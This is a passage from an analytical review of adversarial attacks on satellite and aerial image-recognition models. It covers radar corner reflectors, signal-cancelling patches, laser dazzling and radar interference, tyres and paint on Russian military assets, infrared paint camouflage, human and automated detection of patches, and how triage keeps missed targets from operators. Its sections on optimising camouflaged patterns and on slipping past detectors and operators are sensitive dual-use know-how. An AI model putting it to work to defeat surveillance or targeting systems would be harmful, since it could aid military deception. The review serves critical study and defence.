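The random placement is a valuable control that many patch studies lack, and it suggests that a bright spot alone seldom fools the classifier. But this control makes the optimised arrangement look slightly better than it is, because Lemeire and colleagues randomised the reflectors' tilt as well as their positions, so some probably pointed away from the radar and looked dim. Randomising only the positions would have been a fairer test. Placement clearly matters a great deal, since the algorithm still reached 59.8% when it optimised positions alone, with fixed and sensible angles.

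Several other features of the test favoured the attacker. The MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues assumed that a reflector's peak would be half as bright as the strongest pixels on a typical vehicle. Their simulation ignored echoes that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle, as well as the possibility that the vehicle would block the radar's view of a reflector. Some of the test images had also been used to train the classifier. Because all the images of one vehicle type show the same physical scene, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the surroundings, which could make it easier to fool than a model trained on varied scenes.

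In a real attack, someone would have to place each reflector accurately on or near the vehicle, and do it again whenever the vehicle moved. Some of the calculated positions could block a hatch or an optical sight.

Lemeire and colleagues know of no physically demonstrated adversarial attack on a SAR recognition model. Researchers in this field often call an attack "physical" if its simulated effects obey some of the rules of radar imaging. One earlier method broke even those rules by putting false echoes in a vehicle's radar shadow, where no pulse arrives to be reflected. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers (2023)*, like Lemeire and colleagues, proposes placing small false objects near the target and uses a model to calculate how they would appear in the radar image.

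Lemeire and colleagues also argue that attackers have less need to be subtle with SAR, because people find the images hard to read and operators therefore depend on software. An analyst used to grainy images full of bright dots might well miss an unexplained one beside a tank, but this is a guess, since the study involved no analysts. On the ground, anyone walking past would notice eight metal reflectors around a tank.

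### Making a ship fade

A transmitter could in principle make a target look darker, which a reflector can't do. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a pattern to subtract from ships in radar images. On 100 test images, it lowered the accuracy of the object detector YOLOv5 from 97.9% to 37.2%. The detector missed 41% of the ships, compared with 4% before, and reported about one false ship per image. The best of three older patch methods lowered the accuracy only to 64.0%.

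That comparison isn't fair. Zhang and colleagues used the ships' known positions to choose the size and location of their own pattern, but placed the older patches at random. They also report no test of simply dimming the ships evenly. Dimming alone might hide many of them, because ships stand out in radar images mainly by being brighter than the sea.

The experiment used only stored images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a jamming signal could produce the same effect, but weakening a radar echo is harder than subtracting pixel values because a transmitter can only add a signal. The echo weakens only if the

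peaks of the added wave line up almost exactly with its troughs. For radars with wavelengths of 3 to 6 centimetres, a distance error of about one centimetre is enough to turn cancellation into reinforcement, and a ship moves much more than that in the waves. The result therefore shows that the object detector is vulnerable to a certain kind of darkening, but it is weak evidence that anyone could cause that darkening from a ship.

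### What carries over to orbit

Much of the research on camera attacks doesn't apply to satellites because the attacks work only at short range. Kühr and colleagues estimated the range of 15 attacks on the sensor and optics of vehicle cameras as below 10 centimetres for four, one metre or less for another four, and below 10 metres for the other seven. An attacker who can hold an antenna 5 centimetres from a camera cable has easier ways to tamper with the camera. Sound can't reach a satellite. Radio interference weakens with the square of the distance, so an attacker 500 kilometres below a satellite would need roughly a trillion times the power that works from half a metre. A directional antenna would make up part of the difference, but the satellite's metal structure would shield the electronics.

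Light travels much better. A laser beam spreads slowly and a satellite's telescope is built to gather light, which is why reports of interference with working optical satellites involve lasers. Controlling the effect precisely is difficult. The lens that Phan and colleagues used has a field of view of 54 degrees. A telescope that records a strip 15 kilometres wide from 500 kilometres up has a field of view of less than 2 degrees, and light from outside it reaches the sensor only as stray reflections, if at all. The satellite also covers about 7 kilometres of ground per second. It records a scene 15 kilometres long in roughly two seconds, often line by line, and the attacker would have to vary the light in step with a readout that nobody on the ground can observe. Dazzling part of an image seems feasible under these conditions, but writing a chosen perturbation into it is much harder, and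 none of these laboratory studies comes close to showing it.

Drones are more exposed than satellites because they carry ordinary cameras with wide lenses and fly at heights of tens of metres, within or just beyond the range of some light-based attacks.

Another obstacle for attackers is not knowing how the images are processed. Phan and colleagues needed many pairs of raw and finished images to imitate a processor, but a satellite operator's customers usually receive only the finished images, already calibrated and fitted to a map. An attacker who guesses the processing wrongly can expect a drop in success like the one between the two commercial processors.

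Corner reflectors avoid most of these problems. The echoes from a reflector and the vehicle beside it weaken together with distance, so their relative brightness stays the same. The reflector also needs no power or timing. Resolution does matter, however. The MSTAR images have 0.3-metre pixels, but in an image with 10-metre pixels, a tank and all the reflectors around it would merge into one or two bright pixels.

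Satellites follow predictable paths, and anyone can look up many of them. An attacker who worries about one particular satellite could therefore estimate its viewing direction in advance and might manage with a single reflector, although Lemeire and colleagues treat exact knowledge of the radar's direction as unrealistic. The 99.2% success rate for that case is optimistic because they measured it on the same image they had used for the design. Planning for every satellite also becomes harder as their number grows. ICEYE, a commercial operator, had 48 radar satellites in orbit by June 2025, and each can pass over the same vehicle from a different direction.

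## Interference and deception seen in practice

Armed forces have shone lasers at satellites, switched on radars beneath them and laid car tyres on bombers. Their aims differ, and some may not have meant to affect an image at all. Blinding a sensor spoils the image or prevents the operator from getting one. An image must look believable to fool an analyst, but a model may fail on one that any person would find strange. Public evidence rarely establishes which of these effects they intended.

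### Stripes over Crimea

Anyone can download images from Sentinel-1, a European Space Agency (ESA) radar satellite. Damien Symon, an analyst who works with public data, noticed interference near Sevastopol in its November 2023 images of Crimea. Universe Magazine described the interference as lines of flares in a rectangle measuring several tens of kilometres. According to Naval News' *Russia’s Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible*, it appeared on the morning of 23 November and was worse the next evening, when it hid the whole city and the ships in its harbour.

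Naval News attributed the interference to Russian jamming. Ships in the harbour had been reporting false positions about 8 kilometres away since early November, which suggested that someone nearby was also jamming satellite navigation. Sentinel-1 uses a range of frequencies called C-band. Satim, a company that analyses radar images, confirmed that radar satellites using another range, X-band, seemed unaffected. Naval News therefore suggested that the jammer was aimed at C-band radars, but added that Sentinel-1 might not be the main target.

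Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* came to a different conclusion. It thought the most likely source was the surveillance radar of Russia's S-400 air-defence system, and it knew of no Russian ground-based jammer for C-band, the band Sentinel-1 uses. Air-defence radars also use C-band, and when Sentinel-1 passes over one that is switched on, it receives the radar's pulses along with its own echoes. These appear in the image as a stripe about 250 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide. Two ESA managers responsible for Sentinel-1 told the magazine that such interference was "not infrequent" and had occurred several times during the war. They did not consider it deliberate, and said that ground radars may legitimately use the same band.

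Satim's observation doesn't show whether the source was a jammer or a radar, because a C-band air-defence radar would leave X-band satellites unaffected, just as a C-band jammer would. Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, pointed out that an image from 28 October had no flares, but crews switch radars on and off as well as jammers. Interference in other places is better evidence. Bellingcat's *Radar Interference Tracker*, a public tool that plots such interference over time, includes an American missile range among its examples, and an attack on a European satellite is an unlikely explanation there. An ordinary radar therefore seems more likely than a jammer in Crimea too, though nobody has proved it.

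Whatever their source, the stripes hide part of the scene without imitating anything in it. A model might make mistakes on such an image, but there is no sign that anyone designed the stripes with a model in mind.

This kind of interference isn't always obvious, either. The Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond* recounts how Harel Dan, an Israeli analyst of map data, accidentally changed the noise levels of Sentinel-1 images and saw coloured Xs appear all over the globe. Patriot air-defence radars work in the same frequency range as Sentinel-1, so the marks could reveal their positions. The interference was already in public data, but Dan saw it only after he changed the settings.

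### Lasers aimed at satellites

A laser can dazzle a sensor, temporarily swamping it with light brighter than the scene, or blind it, damaging it permanently. Hendrickx draws this distinction in *Peresvet* and adds that either takes relatively little power because imaging sensors are so sensitive. There is little public evidence that anyone has done either to another country's satellite.

The best-known case is from 2006. SpaceNews reported that Donald Kerr, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, had confirmed that a ground-based laser in China had illuminated at least one American satellite. Kerr called the incident a test and said that it had not degraded American monitoring. SpaceWar's *China Has Not Attacked US Satellites Says DoD* reported that the Pentagon denied any Chinese attack. The case is good evidence that a laser reached a satellite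 and that the Americans noticed, but not that any image changed. Hendrickx writes only that China "may even have tested" dazzling on American satellites.

In October 1997, the United States fired a laser at one of its own satellites. SpaceNews describes two firings, a one-second firing to simulate an accident and a ten-second one to represent an attack. Data from the satellite and the ground confirmed that the beam reached the satellite. But even though the Pentagon controlled both the laser and the satellite, it lost data that could have helped show how much power is needed to disable or damage the sensor.

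An attacker who doesn't own the satellite has even less information. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025), a yearly review of anti-satellite weapons, notes that attackers may find it hard to tell whether a non-destructive laser attack worked. This matters more for an adversarial perturbation than for dazzling, because an attacker who refines a pattern by querying the model needs to see its outputs, and a laser operator on the ground usually can't.

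Philip Coyle, who was the Pentagon's director of testing in 1997, told SpaceNews that a dazzling laser must also operate at roughly the wavelength of the sensor. An attacker would therefore need several lasers to dazzle every band of a multispectral sensor. If the attacker dazzled only one band, the others should still look normal, and the mismatch might reveal the attack.

Russia has a truck-towed laser called Peresvet. The chief of its general staff has said that Peresvet conceals the movements of mobile missiles, and officials claim that it can blind satellites up to 1,500 kilometres away. Secure World Foundation thinks it can probably dazzle satellites temporarily. In May 2022, Russian officials claimed that Peresvet or a more advanced version was in use in Ukraine, but the foundation found no evidence for this. It attributes some social media reports of lasers in the sky to the weather.

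The Space Review's *Kalina* describes a second Russian laser, still under construction in the Caucasus in 2022. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors. Both sources describe what the weapons could do rather than actual incidents.

More recent assessments add no confirmed case of a satellite being dazzled. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Space Threat Assessment 2025*, Swope (2025) found no public indication that any country had tested or used a laser dazzler in the previous year. The main updates in Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) include French and German interest in such lasers, but no instance of anyone dazzling a satellite. The report finds that countries at war are using non-destructive means against space systems,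 but that category includes jamming and cyberattacks as well as dazzling.

### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, a commercial satellite photographed Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres on their wings and part of the fuselage. The tyres' purpose was unclear when The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) reported on the images. Some observers thought they might physically protect the aircraft from drones. According to Aussiedlerbote, a NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to defend against drones, but it was uncertain whether they had any effect.

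The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* argued in 2023 that the tyres Russia was placing on its bombers were meant to confuse missiles. Some missiles compare an infrared picture of what lies ahead with stored pictures of the target, and tyres change the aircraft's appearance. A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that an American official had confirmed this explanation.

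The official, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She gave the tyres as an example in a talk about retraining models, and her quoted remarks include no test results or evidence of Russia's intentions. They make it credible that the tyres affect models, but it is still an inference that Russia used them for that purpose.

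The practice also spread to Olenya, an Arctic base, where DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers. The Russian air force evidently thought the tyres were worth the trouble, but old tyres are so cheap that their use is weak evidence of how well they work.

Tyres could confuse a model without being carefully arranged, just as random noise on vehicles confused some object detectors in PADetBench. If the Russians did mean to mislead a missile's software, the tyres are an improvised physical attack on a model. There is no public evidence that anyone calculated where to put them.

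The tyres were obvious to anyone with a good satellite picture. A car tyre is about 65 centimetres across, or roughly two pixels at a ground sample distance (GSD) of 0.3 metres, and a bomber's wing carries many of them. The attack may still have worked on the software in a missile.

### Painted shapes and painted ships

Russian forces also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels, next to real bombers. At a naval base, they made a submarine silhouette with a fake sail, the tower on top of the hull. According to The War Zone, these decoys were most likely intended to draw missiles away from real targets. They might also mislead a hurried analyst counting aircraft, although a flat painting casts no shadow. Here too, satellite images revealed the decoys at Engels.

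In June 2023, Naval News reported new camouflage on Russian warships in the Black Sea that makes their length and shape hard to judge from above. On the frigate Admiral Makarov, dark paint covers the bow and the helicopter pad. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* judged that the paint wouldn't fool an experienced analyst with time to study the picture, though it could slow the work down. It suggested that a model that identifies ships by length and shape might be easier to fool than a person. This is a reasonable guess, but Naval News reported no test of a model on ordinary photographs of the ships.

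The War Zone suggested that the paint was instead meant to confuse the infrared image matching of the Storm Shadow missile, which Ukraine had just begun to use. The navy could therefore have intended the camouflage to confuse analysts, models that process satellite images, missiles, or all three.

Satim showed Naval News that its model could still identify the classes of the camouflaged ships in a radar image. The company puts the model's accuracy above 90%. This was a vendor's demonstration, and ordinary paint has little effect on radar. The result is a good argument for using a second type of sensor, but it is not evidence that models can identify camouflaged ships in photographs.

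Russia tried to deceive radar satellites in 2022 by placing barges with radar reflectors near ports and bridges. Naval News reports that most observers think the attempt failed and that the Russian navy later abandoned it. Lemeire and colleagues used an algorithm to place the reflectors in their simulation, but nothing suggests that the navy did.

### No public case of an optimised pattern

There is no public evidence that any of these cases involved a pattern optimised against a recognition model. The tyres come closest, because an official has described their effect on such models.

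Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about threats to AI analysis of satellite images, cites the patch studies by Czaja and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, as well as two reports on the Crimean interference. The Crimean reports describe real interference with no known connection to a model, and nobody used the optimised patterns in the patch studies outside a test. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a conference abstract, lists four threat scenarios for satellite analysis: model evasion (the use of misleading inputs), poisoned training data, data theft and model theft.

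An outsider might not recognise an optimised pattern even in a clear photograph. An algorithm could have chosen the positions of the tyres at Engels, and they might look no different from tyres a ground crew put down at random. Testing the photograph on public models would show whether the arrangement fools them, but not how it was chosen. To establish that, an investigator would need the designers' records or the model they had attacked.

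### The cases nobody noticed

All of these cases became public because somebody noticed something and then published it. If $N$ attacks take place, people notice a fraction $d$ of them, and a fraction $r$ of those become public, then the number of known cases is

$$K = N\,d\,r$$

Without $d$ and $r$, the number of known cases is not enough to estimate the total. The known cases also give a distorted picture of what attacks look like. Suppose there are 10 conspicuous attacks and 100 subtle ones, people notice 90% of the conspicuous attacks and 1% of the subtle ones, and everything they notice becomes public. The public record then contains nine conspicuous attacks and one subtle one. Someone who read only that record would conclude that attacks are easy to see, even though 100 of the 110 went unnoticed.

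Much of what people notice stays secret. Victoria Samson of Secure World Foundation said in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* that events in space get classified very quickly. After the Chinese laser test, an American spokesman declined to say when it had happened or whether there had been only one. Governments have good reason to keep quiet when their analysts or models have been fooled, and so do attackers whose methods still work.

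The public record also includes events that probably weren't attacks, such as the Crimean stripes. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the think tank the Stimson Center, told SpaceNews that it is difficult if not impossible to determine the intent of a country that fires a laser at a satellite.

The same bias affects any comparison between physical and digital attacks. All the cases here are physical, and tyres or painted ships stay in view for weeks while satellites from several companies pass over. A faint edit to a stored file leaves nothing on the ground to photograph. Secure World Foundation's 2026 report documents major breaches of computer systems at ESA, which runs Earth observation satellites, though a breach doesn't mean that anyone altered an image. The lack of digital attacks in the news is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen, and no evidence that they are easier to detect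 than physical ones.

A systematic search can remove some of this bias for radar interference. Bellingcat's tool lets anyone examine a place over time, including dates when nobody reported anything unusual. It works because the interference leaves a recognisable mark, which a well-designed adversarial pattern may not. To measure how often people or software miss such patterns, researchers have to plant known attacks among ordinary images and count how many go undetected.

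## What human inspectors can and cannot see

A person can miss an attack because the screen doesn't show the wavelength bands that contain it. The pattern may also be visible but look like rust or bare soil. Or a model may sort the images first, so that nobody opens the one containing the attack. Strictly, only a pattern in an undisplayed band is imperceptible, although researchers also use the word for patterns that merely blend in.

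### Paint that differs in the infrared

In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) designed a pattern for a spectral band that ordinary colour pictures leave out. They targeted a copy of CloudScout, a model that labels images cloudy or clear on board the European satellite PhiSat-1. They trained the copy on images from Sentinel-2, which records 13 bands, and it labelled 95% of its test images correctly.

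The model uses only three of those bands: band 1 (at the violet end of blue), band 2 (blue) and band 8 (near infrared). An ordinary colour picture shows bands 4, 3 and 2 as red, green and blue. The inspector and the model therefore have only the blue band in common. Two green paints that look the same to a person can reflect very different amounts of infrared, so a pattern can match the terrain on the screen and still mislead the model. To find one, the optimiser minimises

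$$L = \Psi + \alpha\Phi + \beta\Omega$$

$\Psi$ is small when the model classifies a clear scene containing the pattern as cloudy with high confidence. $\Phi$ keeps each pixel close to an existing paint. $\Omega$, the camouflage term, measures the difference between the pattern and a piece of the chosen terrain in the three visible bands.

Du and colleagues bought samples of 80 exterior paints, measured their reflectance with a spectrometer and converted the results to Sentinel-2's bands. They then required every pixel of the pattern to be a mixture of these paints, and calculated the mixture's reflectance by averaging those of the paints. This is correct for separate stripes of paint inside one pixel, but less accurate for paints stirred together.

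The paint samples were the only physical part of the experiment. The pattern is 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and each pixel covers 20 metres, so a physical version would measure 2 kilometres on each side. Du and colleagues could not afford to build it and had no satellite to photograph it, so they pasted the pattern into 400 clear test images.

| Limits on the pattern | Camouflage | Clear images labelled cloudy |
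|---|---|---|
| No pattern | – | 0% |
| Any reflectance | None | 97% |
| Mixtures of real paints | None | 88% |
| Mixtures of real paints | Hills | 86% |
| Mixtures of real paints | Desert | 75% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | None | 81% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | Hills | 72% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | Desert | 63% |

Camouflaging the patch to match the hills barely reduced the attack's success rate when the optimiser could mix paints freely, and reduced it rather more when the colours had to stay close to single paints. But these rates are averages over scenes from around the world, and the camouflage was matched to only one scene, so the patch would probably have stood out in most of the test images. The table doesn't show how often the attack works in scenes where the patch blends in.

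Du and colleagues judged from example pictures that the camouflaged patterns were "less perceptible" than the others, but they didn't ask anyone to look for the patterns.

How well the camouflage works also depends on the display. Band 1 is next to blue, so a paint that matches the terrain in blue will usually come close in band 1 too. The attacker can therefore vary the paint mostly in the near infrared. Analysts often display that band as red because healthy vegetation reflects it strongly, and the square might be obvious there. Extra bands also protected the model. When Du and colleagues gave it all 13 bands, a pattern made of near-single paints fooled it in 4% of the test images instead of 81%.

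Breaking the square into smaller pieces didn't work well. Four squares with the same total area fooled the model in 13% of images when far apart and 38% when close together. Du and colleagues point out that some airports and solar farms cover more than 4 square kilometres, so the size is feasible, but people on the ground would certainly notice the painting.

### Rust, sand and muted colours

Most attempts at concealment leave the pattern in view and make it look ordinary. In *Rust-Style Patch* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues gave their patches the texture of rust. The attack succeeded in 78.2% of cases on NWPU VHR-10, a collection of aerial and satellite images. They tested the physical version on everyday objects, not on anything photographed from above.

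Their evidence that the patches look natural is a score of 0.926 on the structural similarity index (SSIM). The index compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in many small windows and averages the results, and identical images score 1. If a patch covers a fraction $f$ of the image and the windows inside it have an average similarity of $s$, the score is roughly

$$\text{SSIM} \approx (1-f) + f s$$

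SSIM measures how much of the picture has changed, so it is a poor guide to whether the change looks suspicious. A patch that covers 5% of the image scores about 0.95 even if nothing inside it resembles the original. A bright pink patch would score nearly as well as a rusty one, and real rust would lower the score too. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the score fell from 0.985 to 0.812 as the relative size of the patch grew from 6% to 40%, but the increase in size alone could explain that drop.

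Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, tried to make a patch on an aircraft less conspicuous by penalising strong colours:

$$C = \sqrt{\operatorname{sd}(a)^2 + \operatorname{sd}(b)^2} + 0.3\sqrt{\bar{a}^2 + \bar{b}^2}$$

Here $a$ is the red value minus the green value, and $b$ is the average of red and green, minus blue. The formula uses the standard deviation (sd) and mean (marked with a bar) of $a$ and $b$ across the patch. It comes from a study in which people rated how colourful pictures were, so it is based on human judgement, though not of patches on aircraft. In any shade of grey, red, green and blue are equal, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero. A black-and-white chessboard pattern would therefore get a perfect score, even though an inspector would easily notice it on a wing.

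Muting the colours also made the attack much weaker. An ordinary small patch, without muted colours, cut the object detector's average precision to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for random noise of the same size. But *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which builds patterns from flat-coloured cells, reports one test in which the palette with the least varied colours, "Sahara", gave the strongest attack. Those patterns were for hiding people from ground-level cameras, so the result is only weak evidence about aircraft seen from above.

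Other designers conceal the pattern by limiting its colour or style during optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues penalise a pixel only when its colour differs from a reference design by more than a set amount, on a scale that approximates human colour vision. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, also limit how perceptible the colours are, and call the result "imperceptible". Yan and colleagues compare the pattern with the style of the nearby ground and with the background as a whole.

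These limits probably make patterns less garish, but a colour scale only predicts whether a person can tell two colours apart. It does not predict whether an analyst will notice a rectangle on a wing. Some attempts to blend a patch into its scene also have a purpose other than hiding it from people. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) adjusts patches to the background's light and colours so that the attacker optimises something close to what a camera will record.

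### What people said when asked

Researchers who claim that an attack looks natural seldom test this on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attack natural or stealthy. Eleven offered no experiment in support, and only five had asked people to judge it.

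Li and colleagues then ran their own large test, with 126 people recruited on a university campus. The participants looked at simulated pictures of cars for 2.5 seconds each and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. Cars without an attack scored 3.93 on average, while the most natural of five attacks scored 2.77. Two of the five had been described as more natural-looking than other attacks. The cars without an attack still scored about a point below the maximum, perhaps because the pictures were simulated, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

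People rated attacks as more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and changing the viewing conditions alone improved naturalness by up to 35%. One attack could look more natural than another from most angles but less natural from a few. A designer can therefore make almost any pattern look well hidden by showing a single flattering picture. Distance should help an attacker whose pattern is seen from far above, though the test covered only distances found on a street.

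In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) did better by imitating damage to traffic signs, such as cracks, dirt and peeling paint. Thirty-two people rated the realism of the pictures on a five-point scale, with no time limit.

| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| Simulated wear | 3.66 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 1.66 |

Irshad and colleagues say that people find signs with simulated wear about as realistic as real ones. Their statistical test shows only that the four ratings are not all the same, which the low scores for lasers and shadows alone could explain. It doesn't establish that people can't tell simulated wear from real wear. Still, simulated wear clearly looked more believable than lasers or shadows, and it might also look believable on roofs and aircraft, since they wear too.

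Unlike these studies, *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) compared physical patterns with digital noise. In its test, 130 people viewed one picture at a time and judged whether it was "natural and realistic". The digital examples used projected gradient descent with a bound of 16/255, twice the common value.

| Attack | Judged natural and realistic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial patch | 19.0% |
| Digital noise | 77.3% |
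| Pattern in a natural style | 80.7% |

People rejected pictures with the patch far more often than pictures with the noise, which is strong evidence against a general claim that physical attacks are harder to see. The natural style did about as well as the noise, and its lead of 3.4 percentage points could be chance, given about 650 answers for each attack. The study used everyday pictures, all of which contained an attack. Without untouched photographs, the study can't show whether the 23% who rejected the digital pictures had noticed the noise or would have rejected some ordinary photographs too.

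These results help to explain why reviews contradict each other, since a bright optimised patch is easier to notice than a worn sign. Wei and colleagues say that digital perturbations are usually imperceptible, and that designers struggle to make physical ones fool the model, escape notice and cope with changing conditions all at once. Irshad and colleagues also consider physical attacks often more conspicuous. But in *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models*, a survey of 114 papers, Peng, Zhang and colleagues write that attacks using everyday objects or natural phenomena deceive human observers fairly well.

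On balance, the majority view seems right for remote sensing. Digital attackers limit how visible their changes can be, then look for the strongest attack within that limit. Physical attackers need strong contrast for the pattern to survive the air and the camera, and they add the disguise afterwards. The disguise often weakens the attack, as it did with the cloud pattern and the muted aircraft patch. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2026), which tested camouflage on a 1:24 scale model, found the same trade-off and confirmed it with both human evaluation and image statistics.

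Digital noise that stays within the limit may still become visible when an analyst stretches the image's contrast, as analysts often do to bring out detail in a dull image. A fivefold stretch turns a change of 8 brightness steps into one of 40, which may show up as speckle.

### Trained analysts

The people in these studies were mostly students and online workers. An image analyst has seen thousands of airfields and may spot a misplaced object that a student would accept. But analysts also know that sensors and processing produce harmless oddities, so they may be quicker to dismiss a strange texture.

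No published experiment appears to have had trained analysts search satellite images for physical and digital adversarial patterns. In the closest study, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 American intelligence analysts tried to tell real photographs of people from AI-generated ones. They had unlimited time and could zoom in. They were right 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

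After a 30-minute lesson on typical flaws, the analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Kamali and colleagues used different pictures before and after the lesson and swapped the two sets between groups, so an easier second set can't explain the gain. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by about 14 points because the analysts were less likely to call them fake.

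AI-generated faces have flaws that an adversarial pattern on a roof wouldn't have, so the percentages don't apply to such patterns. The study does suggest that professional experience doesn't make people reliable at spotting manipulation, even when they know to look for it.

It also made the analysts' task unusually easy, because half of the images were fake. Suppose that one satellite image in 1,000 contained an attack, and that analysts judged both altered and ordinary images correctly 81% of the time. In 100,000 images, they would catch 81 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 19,000 false alarms, more than any organisation could investigate. When attacks are rare, the drop in false alarms after the lesson may therefore be more useful than an improvement in spotting fakes.

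A convincing test for remote sensing would hide physical and digital attacks in analysts' normal work, such as counting aircraft. Camouflage researchers already time how long volunteers take to find a hidden target, and the same measurement would work here. The test should also include harmless oddities, such as tarpaulins and roof repairs, to show whether analysts notice the attacks or just anything unusual.

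### Images that nobody opens

All of this assumes that a person looks at the image. Adhikari and colleagues describe a drone surveillance system in which an object detector searches the images first and passes its detections to an operator, who confirms or rejects them. They expect such a system to cut the work of manual inspection "by several orders of magnitude", but an aircraft the detector misses "will not be forwarded to the operator".

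This kind of triage lets the operator correct false detections but not missed ones. The operator can see that a reported aircraft is really a shed and reject it, but nothing prompts the operator to look for an aircraft the model missed. In one of the software tests by Adhikari and colleagues, a patch a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aircraft made the object detector miss every aircraft, with the detector set so that four out of five of its reports were correct. The patch was colourful, and anyone who opened the picture could have seen it.

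Let $m$ be the probability that the model misses the object, $q$ the share of unreported images that someone checks anyway, and $v$ the probability that a person who looks at the image notices the pattern. The probability that somebody notices is then

$$P = v\,\big[(1-m) + mq\big]$$

If 95% of inspectors would notice a garish patch, but the model misses the object 90% of the time and inspectors check only the images it flags plus a random 1% of the rest, they would notice the patch about 10% of the time. If they looked at every image, they would notice it 95% of the time. Making the patch less garish would gain this attacker little, because nine times out of ten nobody is likely to see it.

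Triage doesn't always keep the image from the operator, though. On a busy airfield, the object detector may miss the aircraft with the patch but report the one beside it. The patch will then be on the operator's screen if the system shows the whole scene, but may not be if it shows only a small crop around each detection. An attack that creates false objects, rather than hiding real ones, would draw the operator's attention.

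The cloud pattern is an extreme case. If a satellite discards cloudy images on board, its operator would never receive the picture and couldn't notice the pattern in any band. The camouflage would matter only for images from other satellites and for people who happened to look.

This applies to both physical and digital attacks, since triage helps hide a faint edit to a file just as it helps hide a patch. But a painted pattern, unlike an edited file, gives inspectors another chance to notice it on each pass. If each pass gave an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of someone noticing a garish patch within ten passes would be about two in three. Real passes are not independent, because a model that misses an aircraft on one pass will probably miss it on later ones.

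## What automated attack detectors catch

An operator could run an attack detector on every incoming image, including those no analyst would otherwise open, and pass on only the ones it flags. Whether the detector misses physical attacks more often than digital ones depends on its design. One that finds sharp-edged stickers may miss a faint change to the whole image, and vice versa.

### Classifiers trained on manipulated images

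The most direct way to detect attacks is to train an image classifier on manipulated and authentic images. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) compared 20 models on this task, including general image models, models pretrained on Earth observation data and vision-language models. The manipulated images contained generative AI edits, small changes to pixel values or adversarial patches, and the classes were balanced.

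The models had the most trouble telling authentic images from images with subtle pixel changes. Patches and AI edits were generally easier to recognise, as long as the test images resembled the training images. This is the closest test so far of Ghamisi and colleagues' claim against automated detection, and for patches the result goes against the claim. The result also fits the imaging physics, since a patch needs strong contrast to remain effective when captured by a camera.

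The subtle changes that were hardest for the models to recognise are also the kind that the American research organisation RAND calls impractical in the physical world.

A patch can also be a digital attack, though. The abstract of Zaveri and Maiya's paper gives the order of difficulty but no scores, and it doesn't specify whether anyone printed the patches. This matters because a patch pasted in by software can have sharper edges and less noise than the scene around it. A classifier could learn to recognise the seam, which a painted pattern wouldn't have.

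The models also did worse on variants of the manipulations that weren't in their training data, and on images from other sources. Zaveri and Maiya warn that a strong benchmark result doesn't necessarily make a model reliable for operational screening. Attackers can choose a variant the defender has never seen, so the weaker results are probably closer to what an operator would get.

The benchmark did not cover fog, camouflage or sensor interference. Its result for patches is weak evidence of how well detectors would catch these attacks, because fog has no border to find, camouflage can imitate ordinary surfaces, and interference may look like an equipment fault.

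### Searching for patches

An object detector that can learn to find aircraft can also learn to find patches. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten existing patches into satellite images and trained a model to find them. On 1,029 test images it scored 0.999 on the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reports that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of patches found):

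$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model had trained on those same ten patches, so this was an easy test. For a harder one, Van Etten made 24 new patches, some partly transparent, to hide vehicles in drone images. He trained a patch finder on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The table gives averages for each group of results.

| Patches | F1 for vehicles | F1 for patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.55 | – |
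| 10 used in training | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 12 new ones | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 2 new ones in black and white | 0.32 | 0.13 |

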